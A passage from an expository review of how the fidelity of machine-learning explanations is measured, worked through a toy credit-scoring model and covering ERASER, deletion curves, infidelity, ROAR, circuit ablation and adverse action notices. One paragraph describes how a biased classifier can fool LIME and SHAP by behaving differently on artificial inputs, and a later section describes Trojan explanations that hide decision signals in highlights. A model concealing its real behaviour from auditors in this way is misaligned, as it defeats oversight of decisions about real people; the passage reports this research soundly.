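| *a*, *b*, *c* | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The missed payment scores 4 on comprehensiveness and the high card balance scores 0, because the loan balance has the same effect when the card balance is removed. On sufficiency, where lower is better, the card balance scores 4 and the missed payment scores 7, because the model gives a missed payment alone a score of zero. The two measures also disagree about the pairs, with {*b*, *c*} better on comprehensiveness and {*a*, *b*} better on sufficiency.

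The last row shows that a rationale that includes the whole application gets the best possible value on both scores. To control for length, *ERASER* turns an attribution into a rationale by keeping a fixed number of top-ranked words, equal to the average length of the rationales that people marked for the same data. It also offers a version that averages each score over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, so that the result doesn't depend on a single cutoff.

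Neither score has a natural pass mark, so *ERASER* also reports the scores of random rankings. On film reviews, random rankings scored 0.058 for comprehensiveness and 0.330 for sufficiency. LIME scored 0.187 and 0.093, better on both than the two other methods tested, which used gradients and attention weights. However, the attention weights were more plausible than LIME, agreeing better with the words that people had marked (0.417 against 0.280).

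### Deletion and insertion curves

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed a related pair of tests for heatmaps. Deletion removes pixels from an image, starting with those ranked most important by the heatmap, and plots the probability of the predicted class as pixels are removed. If the heatmap is good, the probability should drop sharply early on, so a small area under the curve is better. Insertion starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. For this test, a large area is better.

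Researchers wanted tests that would not depend on human judgement. Suppose a model recognises cars partly by the road beneath them. A heatmap that marks the road is then correct, but it would count as a mistake if compared with a box a person drew around the car.

For the denied applicant, a ranking is an order in which to remove or restore the three features. Each area below is the area under straight lines joining the scores, divided by the length of the curve. Swapping *b* and *c* changes nothing, so three orders cover every case.

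| Order | Scores during deletion | Deletion area (lower is better) | Scores during insertion | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *c* | 7, 3, 3, 0 | 3.17 | 0, 0, 7, 7 | 3.50 |
| *b*, *a*, *c* | 7, 7, 3, 0 | 4.50 | 0, 3, 7, 7 | 4.50 |
| *b*, *c*, *a* | 7, 7, 0, 0 | 3.50 | 0, 3, 3, 7 | 3.17 |

The order *b*, *a*, *c* is the worst of the three on deletion and the best on insertion. Starting with *b* wastes a step in deletion because *c* is still there, while starting with *a* wastes a step in insertion.

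*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports a similar conflict on real images, where spread-out heatmaps score better on insertion and sharper ones score better on deletion. It favours deletion as the fairer test because deletion starts from the real image and stays close to it at first, while insertion in its set-up starts from a black image.

### Infidelity

Scores based on rankings ignore the size of the numbers in an attribution. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure that uses them:

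infidelity = E[(*I*·Φ − (*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − *I*)))²]

Infidelity is the average squared difference between the drop in a model's output that an attribution implies and the drop that occurs when the input is changed, so zero is perfect. The change, *I*, is drawn at random from a distribution that the evaluator chooses, and is subtracted from the input *x*. For a model *f* and an attribution Φ, the implied drop is *I*·Φ and the actual drop is *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − *I*).

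The denied applicant's result can be attributed to the features with the Shapley vector (8/3, 13/6, 13/6) or with (4, 0, 0), which gives each feature the drop that follows from removing it alone. If the evaluator also removes one feature at a time, the second attribution matches the true drops exactly and has an infidelity of zero. The Shapley vector is off by 1.33, 2.17 and 2.17, for an infidelity of 3.72.

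If the evaluator instead removes both balances together, the score drops by 7. The Shapley vector implies a drop of 4.33, giving a squared error of 7.11. The other attribution implies no drop, giving a squared error of 49. The ranking has reversed, although the model, the applicant and the attributions are the same.

Yeh and colleagues prove in general that the explanation with the lowest infidelity depends on the perturbations used. If the perturbations remove single features, the best explanation lists how much the model's output drops when each feature is removed. If they remove groups of features with the weights that Lundberg and Lee used, it is the list of Shapley values. The choice of perturbation therefore largely decides which method scores best. Yeh and colleagues consider some choices better than others. For images, they remove square patches, because a network loses little information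 when scattered pixels disappear and their neighbours remain.

They also define a measure of stability, the largest change in the explanation when the input moves by at most *r*:

max-sensitivity = max ‖Φ(*f*, *y*) − Φ(*f*, *x*)‖ over all *y* with ‖*y* − *x*‖ ≤ *r*

An explanation that is the same for every input gets a perfect stability score of zero, so stability alone is not evidence of fidelity. In the paper's experiments, though, averaging an explanation over nearby inputs made it more stable and also lowered its infidelity score in most cases.

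Some evaluators use correlation instead of squared error. "Faithfulness correlation", as Shanklin and colleagues describe it, takes random groups of *n* features and correlates each group's total attribution with the drop in output from removing the whole group. For the denied applicant, the Shapley vector has a correlation of +1 when *n* is 1. When *n* is 2, removing both balances causes the largest drop, 7 compared with 4 for each other pair, but the balances have the smallest total attribution, 4.33 compared with 4.83, so the correlation is −1.

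These results don't depend on the credit model's unusual shape. Shanklin and colleagues construct a four-feature model whose output score never falls when a feature is added, and give three attributions for one input. Infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each rank a different attribution first. The rankings differ partly because each score tests a different claim about the model.

### Inputs unlike the training data

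Every perturbation test relies on the model's outputs for altered inputs, which may be unlike anything in the training data. Training fits a model to realistic inputs and does little to constrain its outputs on other inputs.

Suppose none of the lender's past borrowers had a missed payment without a high balance. The credit model gives a person with only the missed payment a score of 0, but another model could give that person a 4 and fit the lender's records equally well. Switching to that model would leave every realistic applicant's score unchanged, but the sufficiency of the missed payment would improve from 7 to 3, ahead of the card balance's 4. Which rationale scores better would therefore depend on how the model scores a kind of applicant who has never appeared.

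In images, the replacement can look like an object. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that an oval region on a plain background may lead a classifier to report a balloon. For insertion, they therefore add pixels to a blurred copy of the image. For deletion, they replace pixels with a constant colour rather than blurring them, because a good classifier can often guess the content of a small blurred region from its surroundings.

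*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how large the effect can be on ImageNet, a big collection of labelled photographs. A network classified 76.68% of the clean images correctly, but only 0.5% after a random 90% of the pixels in each image were replaced with a constant value. A new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to recognise the objects was therefore still there, and most of the original network's drop in accuracy came from the images being unlike those it was trained on.

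A dishonest developer can exploit explanation methods that test a model on artificial inputs, as LIME does and SHAP does in its usual form. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a biased classifier can mislead both methods if it behaves differently on such inputs than on real ones. The explanation then describes the classifier's harmless behaviour on artificial inputs, even though its decisions about real people are biased. *SHLIME* (2025), a later paper on countering these attacks, reprints results from the 2019 paper's tests on COMPAS data, which count how often each feature appears among an explanation's top three. A fidelity score computed from the same sort of artificial inputs would not expose the deception, because the misleading explanation matches the model well on those inputs.

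### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues tried to solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs with a procedure called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Use the explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top *t*% in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and repeat for several values of *t*.

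Low accuracy is good, since it suggests the method found the pixels that carried the information. The new network was trained on altered images, so they are no longer unlike its training data.

Hooker and colleagues showed the benefit of retraining in a small experiment. They generated data with 16 features, only 4 of them informative, and ranked the features in exactly the wrong order. When they removed features in that order without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until they had removed 75% of the features and only the informative ones were left.

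The study tested 18 ways of estimating pixel importance on three collections of photographs. It used 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each. The basic methods, including plain gradient heatmaps, did no better than a random ranking. Two methods that combine many noisy heatmaps, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random, while the original SmoothGrad did worse than a single heatmap.

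The drawback of retraining is that it tests a different network from the one the explanation describes. In the credit case, suppose someone trains new models on the eight possible applicants, with the original model's decisions as the correct answers. Without *a*, the best new model gets five of the eight right, and without *b* it gets seven, so ROAR ranks the missed payment above the card balance. But suppose the two balances are always both high or both low in the training data. A new model could then use *c* in place of *b*, so removing *b* would not lower its accuracy, even though the original formula uses both. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest watching for a sudden fall in accuracy once all the redundant features have been removed.

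*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023; updated version at a 2026 workshop) identifies a different fault. Processing a heatmap without using the model or the image can't add information about the model, so any resulting improvement in the ROAR score can't mean that the heatmap now reveals more.

Their proof uses a two-pixel image in which the first pixel alone determines the correct label. An explanation method ranks the first pixel highest for some models and the second for others, so its output contains some information about the model. A processing step then discards that output and always ranks the first pixel highest. The new output is the same for every model, so it contains no information about any of them. But the ROAR score improves, because ROAR now always removes the pixel that determines the label.

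The same thing happens with real images. Song and colleagues removed a random half of each image in a collection of bird photographs. The retrained network reached 71% accuracy when the missing pixels were scattered and 28% when they formed a single rectangle. Neither choice used any knowledge of the model, so ROAR gives better scores to removal in blocks. Blurring a heatmap makes the removed area more block-like, and it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and 78 of 81 with ROAD, a later variant of the test. It is therefore unclear how much of the advantage Hooker and colleagues found for some methods came from the shape of those methods' heatmaps.

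### Checks with a known answer

The checks described here avoid part of the problem by creating cases where the right result is known in advance. Hooker and colleagues describe one set, by Adebayo and colleagues, that randomises the model's parameters or the labels of its training data and measures how much the explanation changes. A network with random parameters has lost whatever it learned, so a heatmap that stays the same can't have depended on that learning. An edge detector, to take an extreme example, outlines the objects in a photograph and can look like a convincing explanation, but it doesn't use the network, so its output would be identical after randomisation. An explanation that passes the check depends on the model in some way, but it could still be wrong.

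Other researchers have tested the metrics themselves. Tomsett and colleagues borrowed reliability tests from psychology, where researchers check whether different questionnaires meant to measure the same trait agree. According to Shanklin and colleagues, Tomsett's team found that heatmap metrics do not all measure the same notion of fidelity. Hedström and colleagues later scored ten metrics against conditions that a good metric should meet, and none scored perfectly. Both approaches require agreement on the conditions, but *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) observes that there is none.

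Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tried to avoid such conditions by explaining models whose workings anyone can read. They trained decision trees to predict a number from images of circles, squares and crosses, and derived an explanation of each prediction from the tree itself. They regarded these explanations as perfect, so they expected every metric to return its perfect value.

| Metric | Perfect value | Plain black background | Textured background |
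|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | about 86 million |

The figures are averages over 2,000 images. According to the abstract, the best metric was 30% away from the expected value, but the best average in the results, 0.79, is only about 21% away. Three of the four metrics did worse on textured backgrounds, where blacking out a region produces a stranger image than on a black background. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that current metrics are not reliable enough for real use.

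The metrics do disagree, but the benchmark doesn't show that each of them is wrong. We can see which tests a decision tree applied, but they don't determine one correct number for each pixel. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues produced the numbers with their own rule, which marks every pixel the tree checked on its way to the answer and weights it by how mixed the training examples were at that point.

The credit model shows how such an explanation can be true and still score badly. One could write the model as a tree that checks the card balance first and, if it is high, the missed payment. For the denied applicant, the tree never uses the loan balance, so {*a*, *b*} is a true account of the inputs it used. Yet removing *b* leaves her score at 7, because the tree then uses the loan balance instead. A perturbation test would show that *b* had no effect, which is also true. The explanation has mechanistic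 fidelity and the test measures behaviour, so a poor score need not mean that either is faulty. A correlation of 1 is not always the right target either, since the exact Shapley values scored −1 above.

### Intervening inside a network

Changing inputs can't distinguish between two models that always give the same outputs, such as the short credit formula and the four-unit network in the previous section. Researchers therefore test mechanistic fidelity by changing values inside the network.

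One approach tests a "circuit", a part of the network that supposedly accounts for some behaviour. Researchers run the circuit normally, overwrite the values everywhere else in the network (called ablation), and check whether the output stays the same. The result depends on which replacement values they use. For the denied applicant, the four units of the credit network together give 3×2 − 3×1 + 4×2 − 4×1 = 7. The table gives the output for two possible circuits under three kinds of replacement. The averages are over all eight inputs, and the copied values come from an applicant with only a missed payment and a high card balance.

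| Units kept | Others set to zero | Others set to their averages | Others copied from the second applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 3 | 4.5 | 7 |
| Second and third | 5 | 7.5 | 8 |

The second and third units come closer to the correct 7 with zeros or averages, but the first and second give exactly 7 with copied values. The choice of replacement changes what the test measures. Zeros test whether the circuit can produce the score when the other units contribute nothing, while copied values test whether it can account for the difference between two applicants. Ablation can also put a network into a state that no input would cause. For example, no input makes the first unit 0 while the second is 1, but testing the second and third units with zeros creates that combination.

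Another approach, causal abstraction, compares the network with a simpler algorithm step by step. The explanation lists the algorithm's intermediate results, and a mapping matches each one to the part of the network that is supposed to hold it. Researchers run the network on one input, copy the values of one part into a run on another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm's output does when the matching intermediate result is swapped in the same way.

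One might claim that the credit network finds the larger balance, holds it in the first and second units, and multiplies it by 3 + 4*a. To test this, one can copy those two units' values from an applicant with no high balance into the denied applicant's run. The algorithm now multiplies 0 by 7, so the output should be 0, but the network returns 4 because the third and fourth units still hold 2 and 1. The claim fails, even though the algorithm and the network agree on all eight applicants. A different algorithm passes. It adds 3 if there is at least one high balance and another 4 if there is also a missed payment, with the first amount mapped to the first two units and the second to the other two.

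How strict the test is depends on the mapping. Someone could defend the failed claim by mapping the larger balance to the two balance inputs instead of to any unit. Copying those inputs from the applicant with no high balance would then give an output of 0, as the algorithm requires. Every other swap would also succeed, as it would for any network with the right outputs, so the test would measure only behavioural fidelity.

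A very flexible mapping can cause the same trouble deeper in a network. If the units still carry all the information in the input, an unrestricted mapping can recover the input, run the algorithm itself and set the units to whatever values produce the required output. Success would then reveal more about the mapping than about the network. Researchers can limit this by allowing only simple mappings, such as single units or weighted sums of units, but these would miss any result the network stored in a more complicated form.

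## How a fidelity score depends on what the explanation is taken to claim

The Shapley value of the denied applicant's high card balance is 13/6, or about 2.17 points. That number is exactly right if she reads it as the balance's share of her score, but wrong if she reads it as how much her score would fall if she cleared the balance. Her loan balance would still be high, so her score would stay at 7.

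The gap arises because the share averages over every order of switching the features on. Clearing the balance from her actual application corresponds only to the two orders in which the balance comes last, and in both it adds nothing. For the missed payment, the share understates the effect. It is 2.67, but removing the missed payment would lower her score by 4. An applicant who took the shares as effects would expect too much from paying off her card and too little from a clean payment record.

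### What an attribution reveals about nearby inputs

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in the worst case, a broad class of attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at revealing how a model behaves near a given input. The class contains every method with two properties. First, the attributions sum to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some baseline inputs. Second, if the model only adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would get on its own. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one.

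To see the problem, suppose two other lenders score applicants on card balance alone, with straight lines between the values shown.

| Card balance | $1,000 (reference) | $4,000 | $5,000 (applicant) | $6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Model B | 3 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Both models give the card balance an attribution of 5 − 3 = 2. Paying off $1,000 would lower the applicant's score under model A but raise it under model B, and a reader can't tell from the attribution which would happen. The attribution can also change when the model's scores near the applicant's balance do not. If model A scored the reference balance at 9 but its scores between $4,000 and $6,000 stayed the same, the attribution would become −4.

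The proof generalises this example. For any behaviour near the input and any attribution value, some model has both, because its outputs far from the input can make up the difference. Suppose someone sees only the attribution and has to say which of two behaviours the model has. Their lowest chance of being right across all models with one behaviour, plus their lowest chance across all models with the other, is at most 1, the same total they would get by flipping a coin.

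The theorem requires the feature to vary continuously around the input, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect the same result for features with more than a few distinct values. It also requires some of the baseline to lie outside the neighbourhood, and the model to come from a family flexible enough to join up the required pieces, such as neural networks of moderate size. The credit model's yes/no features don't meet these conditions, so its misleading 2.17 is a related failure, not an instance of the theorem.

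A worst-case result does not show how well people could use explanations to predict the behavior of ordinary trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, then checked whether raising the feature increased the output more than lowering it did, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted the results at close to chance in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but every method was close to chance on images.

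They also give an average-case result for models of the form *axⁿ* − *x*, where *a* is drawn from a standard normal distribution and the input is 1. They claim that the attribution and the slope differ in sign for more than a quarter of these models. This requires a condition they don't state, such as a baseline that averages zero. If *n* is 2 and the baseline is always 0.8, which their stated conditions allow, the signs differ for only about 2% of the models.

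Such questions can still be answered. Attributions recover the behaviour of linear models, and the gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. For larger changes, one can query the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for ten features and a model of limited steepness, about 20,000 queries would detect a meaningful sensitivity more than 90% of the time without false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, but many questions are narrower. The denied applicant's question can be answered with one query, by setting the card balance to zero and reading the score.

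Researchers make the same inference in their own work. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on a measure of survival. A rule is either in force or not, so the theorem doesn't cover this case directly, but the inference can still fail. If two rules each raise the measure by 2 on their own but cancel each other out when combined, both have a Shapley value of zero, yet dropping one while keeping the other raises the measure by 2.

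### Three choices behind every score

Perturbation tests also depend on a claim, though their formulas rarely state it. Shanklin and colleagues bring it into view by splitting each test into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which responses from the model count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They write this as

fidelity = 𝒜[ℓ(ω)], with ω drawn from ν

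where ν is the distribution of comparisons, ℓ is the rule that assesses each one, and 𝒜 is the aggregation rule, usually an average. The evaluator must choose the comparisons without consulting the model's outputs, and the assessment may use only the model's scores for the original and altered inputs. Shanklin and colleagues rebuilt eight existing criteria in this form, each of which ranks explanations exactly as the original does.

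| Criterion | Comparison | What counts in favour | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes to the input | The attribution predicts the drop in score | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random groups of features removed | Larger total attributions go with larger drops | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Rationale removed | A large drop | Single comparison |
| Area over the perturbation curve | Top-ranked regions scrambled step by step | A large drop | Average |
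| Prediction gap on important features | Noise added to top-ranked features | A large change in either direction | Average |
| Sufficiency | Only the rationale kept | A high score | Single comparison |
| Insertion | Top-ranked features restored step by step | A high score | Average |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features | Noise added to the other features | A small change | Average |

An evaluator can apply most of these tests to the same explanation, but choosing a test commits them to a reading of what the explanation claims. Scoring the applicant's Shapley values with infidelity treats the values as predicted drops in the model's output, and these predictions are wrong when single features are removed. Keeping only the two top-ranked features and measuring sufficiency treats those features as together enough to produce the denial, and this claim is true.

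Smaller differences between criteria also affect the fidelity score. If altering a top-ranked feature raises the model's output, the explanation scores better on the prediction gap on important features, which measures the size of the change in either direction, but worse on comprehensiveness, which improves only when the output drops.

### Rival concepts, rival specifications and measurement error

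Shanklin and colleagues give three possible reasons why scores disagree. People may have rival concepts of fidelity and disagree about which kinds of facts an explanation has to get right. They may share a concept but specify it differently, by testing different claims. Or they may agree on exactly what to measure but get different scores because their procedures have different errors.

An engineer who wants an explanation to describe the model's internal steps and an auditor who cares only about the model's outputs have rival concepts of fidelity. If one auditor chooses comprehensiveness and another chooses sufficiency, they have rival specifications, because comprehensiveness measures whether the decision depends on the rationale and sufficiency measures whether the rationale is enough for it. If both choose infidelity with the same distribution of perturbations but draw different random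 samples, any disagreement between their scores is measurement error.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that their eight criteria differ in specification. The credit model supports their argument over the measurement-error view. It has only eight possible inputs, so one can calculate every score exactly, without sampling error, and the rankings still conflict.

Their case against rival concepts is weaker. They point out that all eight criteria are based on the model's outputs, but their framework allows only such criteria. It excludes tests of the model's internal workings from the start, so the agreement they find is partly a result of how they chose the criteria. Their other argument doesn't have this weakness. An explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and a list of features or numbers doesn't make one. The list "missed payment, card balance" could mean that the denial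 depends on these features, that they are enough for it, or that they matter more than the rest, so someone has to choose a meaning before anyone can check whether the list is accurate.

They limit their conclusion to feature attributions and rationales, though they suggest that a similar analysis might extend to counterfactual explanations. It does, but counterfactual explanations leave less to specify. "Without the missed payment, you would have been approved" already includes the comparison and the expected result, but not whether the other features would stay the same in practice or whether this is the only change that would work.

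The fidelity of a surrogate such as the additive one depends on whether it is read as a claim about the model's decisions or about its scores. The framework needs a small adjustment for a global surrogate, which has no single explained input to compare with the others.

An auditor could accept the short credit formula as an explanation of the four-unit network while an engineer rejected it, and no choice of inputs would settle their dispute, because the auditor means fidelity to the network's behaviour and the engineer means fidelity to its mechanism. But if two engineers agree to test a circuit, and one replaces the values of the units outside it with zeros while the other uses averages, they share a concept of fidelity and differ only in how they specify the test. The argument therefore applies to choices within either concept, but it gives no reason to prefer one concept over the other.

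### How readers supply a claim

When an explanation comes without a stated claim, readers supply one. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes this as social attribution, an idea from social science that is unrelated to feature attribution. People explain behaviour partly through causes and partly through beliefs and goals, and they do so even for objects. In a 1944 experiment by Heider and Simmel, participants ascribed emotions and intentions to animated shapes. Someone who sees a model repeatedly translate "doctor" with masculine forms may conclude that it believes all doctors are men. Someone who sees a highlighted passage may imagine that the model summarised the text before deciding, or that it decided first and then looked for evidence.

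Their main example is the select-then-predict system, the design of Lei and colleagues, in which a predictor sees only what a selector has marked:

output = predictor(*h* ⊙ *x*), where *h* = selector(*x*)

Here *x* is the text, *h* is a mask of ones and zeros, and ⊙ keeps only the words marked 1. Jacovi and Goldberg show that such highlights can be misleading, even though researchers commonly accept them as faithful because the predictor provably had no other input.

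Suppose two applicants each have a high card balance and a high loan balance, but only one has missed a payment. The selector passes the predictor only the card balance of the applicant who missed a payment and only the loan balance of the other. The predictor denies credit when it receives a card balance and approves it when it receives a loan balance. Both decisions match the credit model's, and each highlight was the predictor's only input. But anyone comparing the highlights would conclude that the lender objects to card debt and tolerates loan debt, when the decisions differed because of the missed payment.

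Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation, meaning one that carries information in a form its readers wouldn't expect. In text, the position of the highlight or the number of commas in it could encode the answer. The selector could also signal one class by leaving out any words typical of the others.

To find out whether real systems allow such codes, they trained a separate network to predict each system's decisions from the mask without the words. They tested the system of Lei and colleagues, a variant by Bastings and colleagues that is trained differently, and FRESH, which trains the selector and predictor separately.

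| Dataset | Chance (%) | Lei and colleagues (%) | Bastings and colleagues (%) | FRESH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
| AG News (news topics) | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 50.0 | 69.1 | – | 54.2 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 33.3 | 33.5 | – | 38.9 |
| 20 Newsgroups (discussion topics) | 5.0 | – | 9.5 | 11.1 |
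| Elec (electronics reviews) | 50.0 | 60.8 | – | 58.4 |

Dashes mark cases where training failed to converge. Every result is above chance, though only barely for the first system on medical trials. The chance figures assume that a system makes each decision equally often. If a system favoured one class, a network could beat chance without learning anything from the mask, which may explain some of the excess.

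In another experiment, with a better control, Jacovi and Goldberg predicted the decisions from simple statistics, such as counts of punctuation marks and capital letters, in either the highlighted text or the full text. For the system of Lei and colleagues on IMDB, accuracy was 57.8% with the highlighted text and 51.2% with the full text. The selection had therefore added a signal that few people would look for. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that these experiments show only that the design doesn't prevent the predictor from using such signals, not that it uses them.

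A dominant selector also misleads, because it makes the decision itself and then passes on a highlight that will lead the predictor to the same decision. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a film review that says "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, but its training also rewards highlights that resemble the ones people choose, so it highlights "disappointed". The predictor then classifies the review as negative. The highlight looks sensible, yet changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would have made the prediction positive.

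The highlight is accurate about the predictor but not about the whole system. Replacing the unmarked word "Iran" would expose this fault, and doing so doesn't require a theory of readers. Such a theory is useful earlier, when someone has to decide whether the highlight implies that the unmarked words had no influence.

### Aligned faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg's remedy is "aligned faithfulness". An explanation has this property if it accurately describes the causes of a decision and the system follows the procedure that people will read into the explanation. They group the claims that someone might take a highlight to make into two procedures. If the highlight is a summary, the system chose it before deciding, and it contains everything that informed the decision. If the highlight is evidence, the system chose it after deciding, to support the decision. A select-then-predict system can't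 guarantee either procedure, because the selector may already have made the decision.

They therefore propose a different sequence, "predict-select-verify":

1. The predictor decides from the full text.
2. The selector chooses a highlight to support that decision.
3. The predictor runs on the highlight alone, to verify that it gives the same answer.

The selector can't influence the decision, which rules out Trojan explanations and dominant selectors. The system is also as accurate as a model that reads the full text, whereas Lei and colleagues' system made 22% more errors on IMDB than a comparable full-text model.

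This guarantee is modest. The denied applicant's missed payment passes verification when paired with either balance, so a highlight that paired it with her card balance might still lead her to expect that paying off the card would help.

Jacovi and Goldberg recognise that many highlights can pass verification, and suggest choosing one by contrast. A person picks a part of the input that they think supports a different decision, and the system finds the smallest addition that restores the actual one. If the applicant thinks her two high balances justified approval, the model does approve on those balances alone, since they score 3. The smallest addition that restores the denial is the missed payment, which is also the only feature whose removal would have changed the outcome.

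*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2022) divides an explanation into evidence taken from the model and an interpretation of that evidence, and argues that only the interpretation can be faithful or unfaithful. On this view, aligned faithfulness does not make fidelity relative to the audience, even though different people can read different procedures into the same highlight. The figure 2.17 by itself is neither faithful nor unfaithful. It is true for every reader that the card balance's average contribution over all orders is 2.17, and false for every reader that clearing the card balance would lower the score by 2.17.

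Different audiences may interpret the same explanation differently. A statistician may read a chart of Shapley values as averages over the orders in which features are added, while an applicant reads it as the effects of paying off debts. The chart would then be aligned for the statistician and misaligned for the applicant, although the truth of each interpretation does not depend on who holds it. Researchers should therefore state which claim a fidelity score tests. Whether readers take the explanation to make that claim is a separate question. Jacovi and Goldberg derived their list of claims from their own analysis, so finding out what people infer requires experiments with readers.

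Alignment also differs from plausibility, since a person can understand a model's reason correctly and still find it absurd. Jacovi and Goldberg see pursuing plausibility as an ethical problem, because someone who wants to understand a decision has not asked to be persuaded that it was right.

### The reasons in a credit denial

Adverse action notices, which American lenders send when they refuse credit, show how far the law can fix what an explanation is taken to claim. Regulation B requires the notices to give specific reasons. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, quotes the passage under which it is not enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or meet internal standards. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the official interpretation requires the reasons to be accurate and forbids leaving out any factor that was a principal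 reason. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which publishes the interpretation, sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant.

The CFPB said in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), since withdrawn, that lenders using AI could not rely on a checklist of sample reasons if those reasons did not accurately describe the decision.

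A lender need not, however, explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice may say "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. A notice that lists "card balance" therefore makes no claim about 2.17 points. But Congress also intended notices to help people correct errors and improve their applications, and for that purpose an applicant will want to know what would happen if she paid off the card.

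To choose reasons within these limits, the procedure by Nair and colleagues at Wells Fargo groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and names the factors with the largest Shapley shares relative to an approved profile. Shanklin and colleagues prove that, for a notice of fixed length, this amounts to choosing the reasons that score highest on a version of faithfulness correlation. The procedure therefore contains an implicit fidelity test, and Shanklin and colleagues ask which parts of that test the legal setting justifies.

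They find good support for comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualified. A notice explains why the lender refused credit instead of granting it, and this comparison shows where the application fell short. One of two example methods in the official interpretation also compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows such a reference, although their illustration uses a more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each predictor. But the law leaves the choice open, because the other example method uses the average of all applicants and the interpretation requires no particular method.

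How to treat factors that act together is even less settled. Shanklin and colleagues describe an applicant whose short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise her risk score by 4 only in combination. A late payment adds 3 on its own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values divide the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons lists the late payment and the inquiries. Yet correcting either of the unlisted factors would lower her score by 4, more than correcting either listed one. If the lender had recorded her credit use wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

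Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would solve the problem in this case but create problems in others. It would give no weight to either of the denied applicant's balances, even though her score would be 0 if neither were high.

Lenders' older scorecards didn't raise this problem because they added up separate points for each factor. In such a sum, a factor's Shapley share equals the change in score from moving that factor alone to its reference value. If the reference has the average number of points on each factor, both also equal the shortfall in points that the official example methods compare, so the regulation's "principal reasons" have the same ranking on all three readings. When factors interact, the readings can differ, and the lender has to choose one. For the denied applicant, with an all-zero reference, a two-reason notice based on Shapley values would name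 the missed payment and either the card balance or the loan balance, which tie. A notice based on single changes would name only the missed payment.

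## How display and prior beliefs change what readers take from an explanation

A lender that has decided which reasons to report must also decide how to show them. It could present the denied applicant's three Shapley values as coloured words, a bar chart or a sentence. The values would be equally accurate in each format, but experiments suggest that the format might affect what she believes after reading them. She might also add conclusions based on what she already thinks about lending, or miss part of the explanation because she only glanced at it.

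### Ratings of randomly coloured words

A heatmap over text colours the background of each word, and a stronger colour means that the word had more influence on the model's output. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested whether people read the colours that way. They showed 50 crowdworkers the same 150 short sentences from English-language reviews, in a different random order for each person, and presented the colours as the explanation of a sentiment classifier. The crowdworkers rated how important one randomly chosen word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7, which produced 7,500 ratings.

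The colours were random and not produced by a model, so the fidelity of a real explanation could not affect the results. The experiment tested only whether people reported the importance that the colours displayed. Random colours also meant that long words were no redder on average than short ones, which made it easier to tell whether readers were responding to a word's colour or its length. A real attribution method might give long words stronger colours, because short words like "the" and "of" rarely matter to a sentiment classifier.

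A given shade has no single correct rating, since one careful person might call a mid-red word a 4 and another a 5. Schuff and colleagues therefore did not count errors. They looked for anything other than colour that helped to predict the ratings, using a regression model of this form:

perceived importance = *f*₁(colour) + *f*₂(word length) + *f*₃(sentence length) + … + person + sentence

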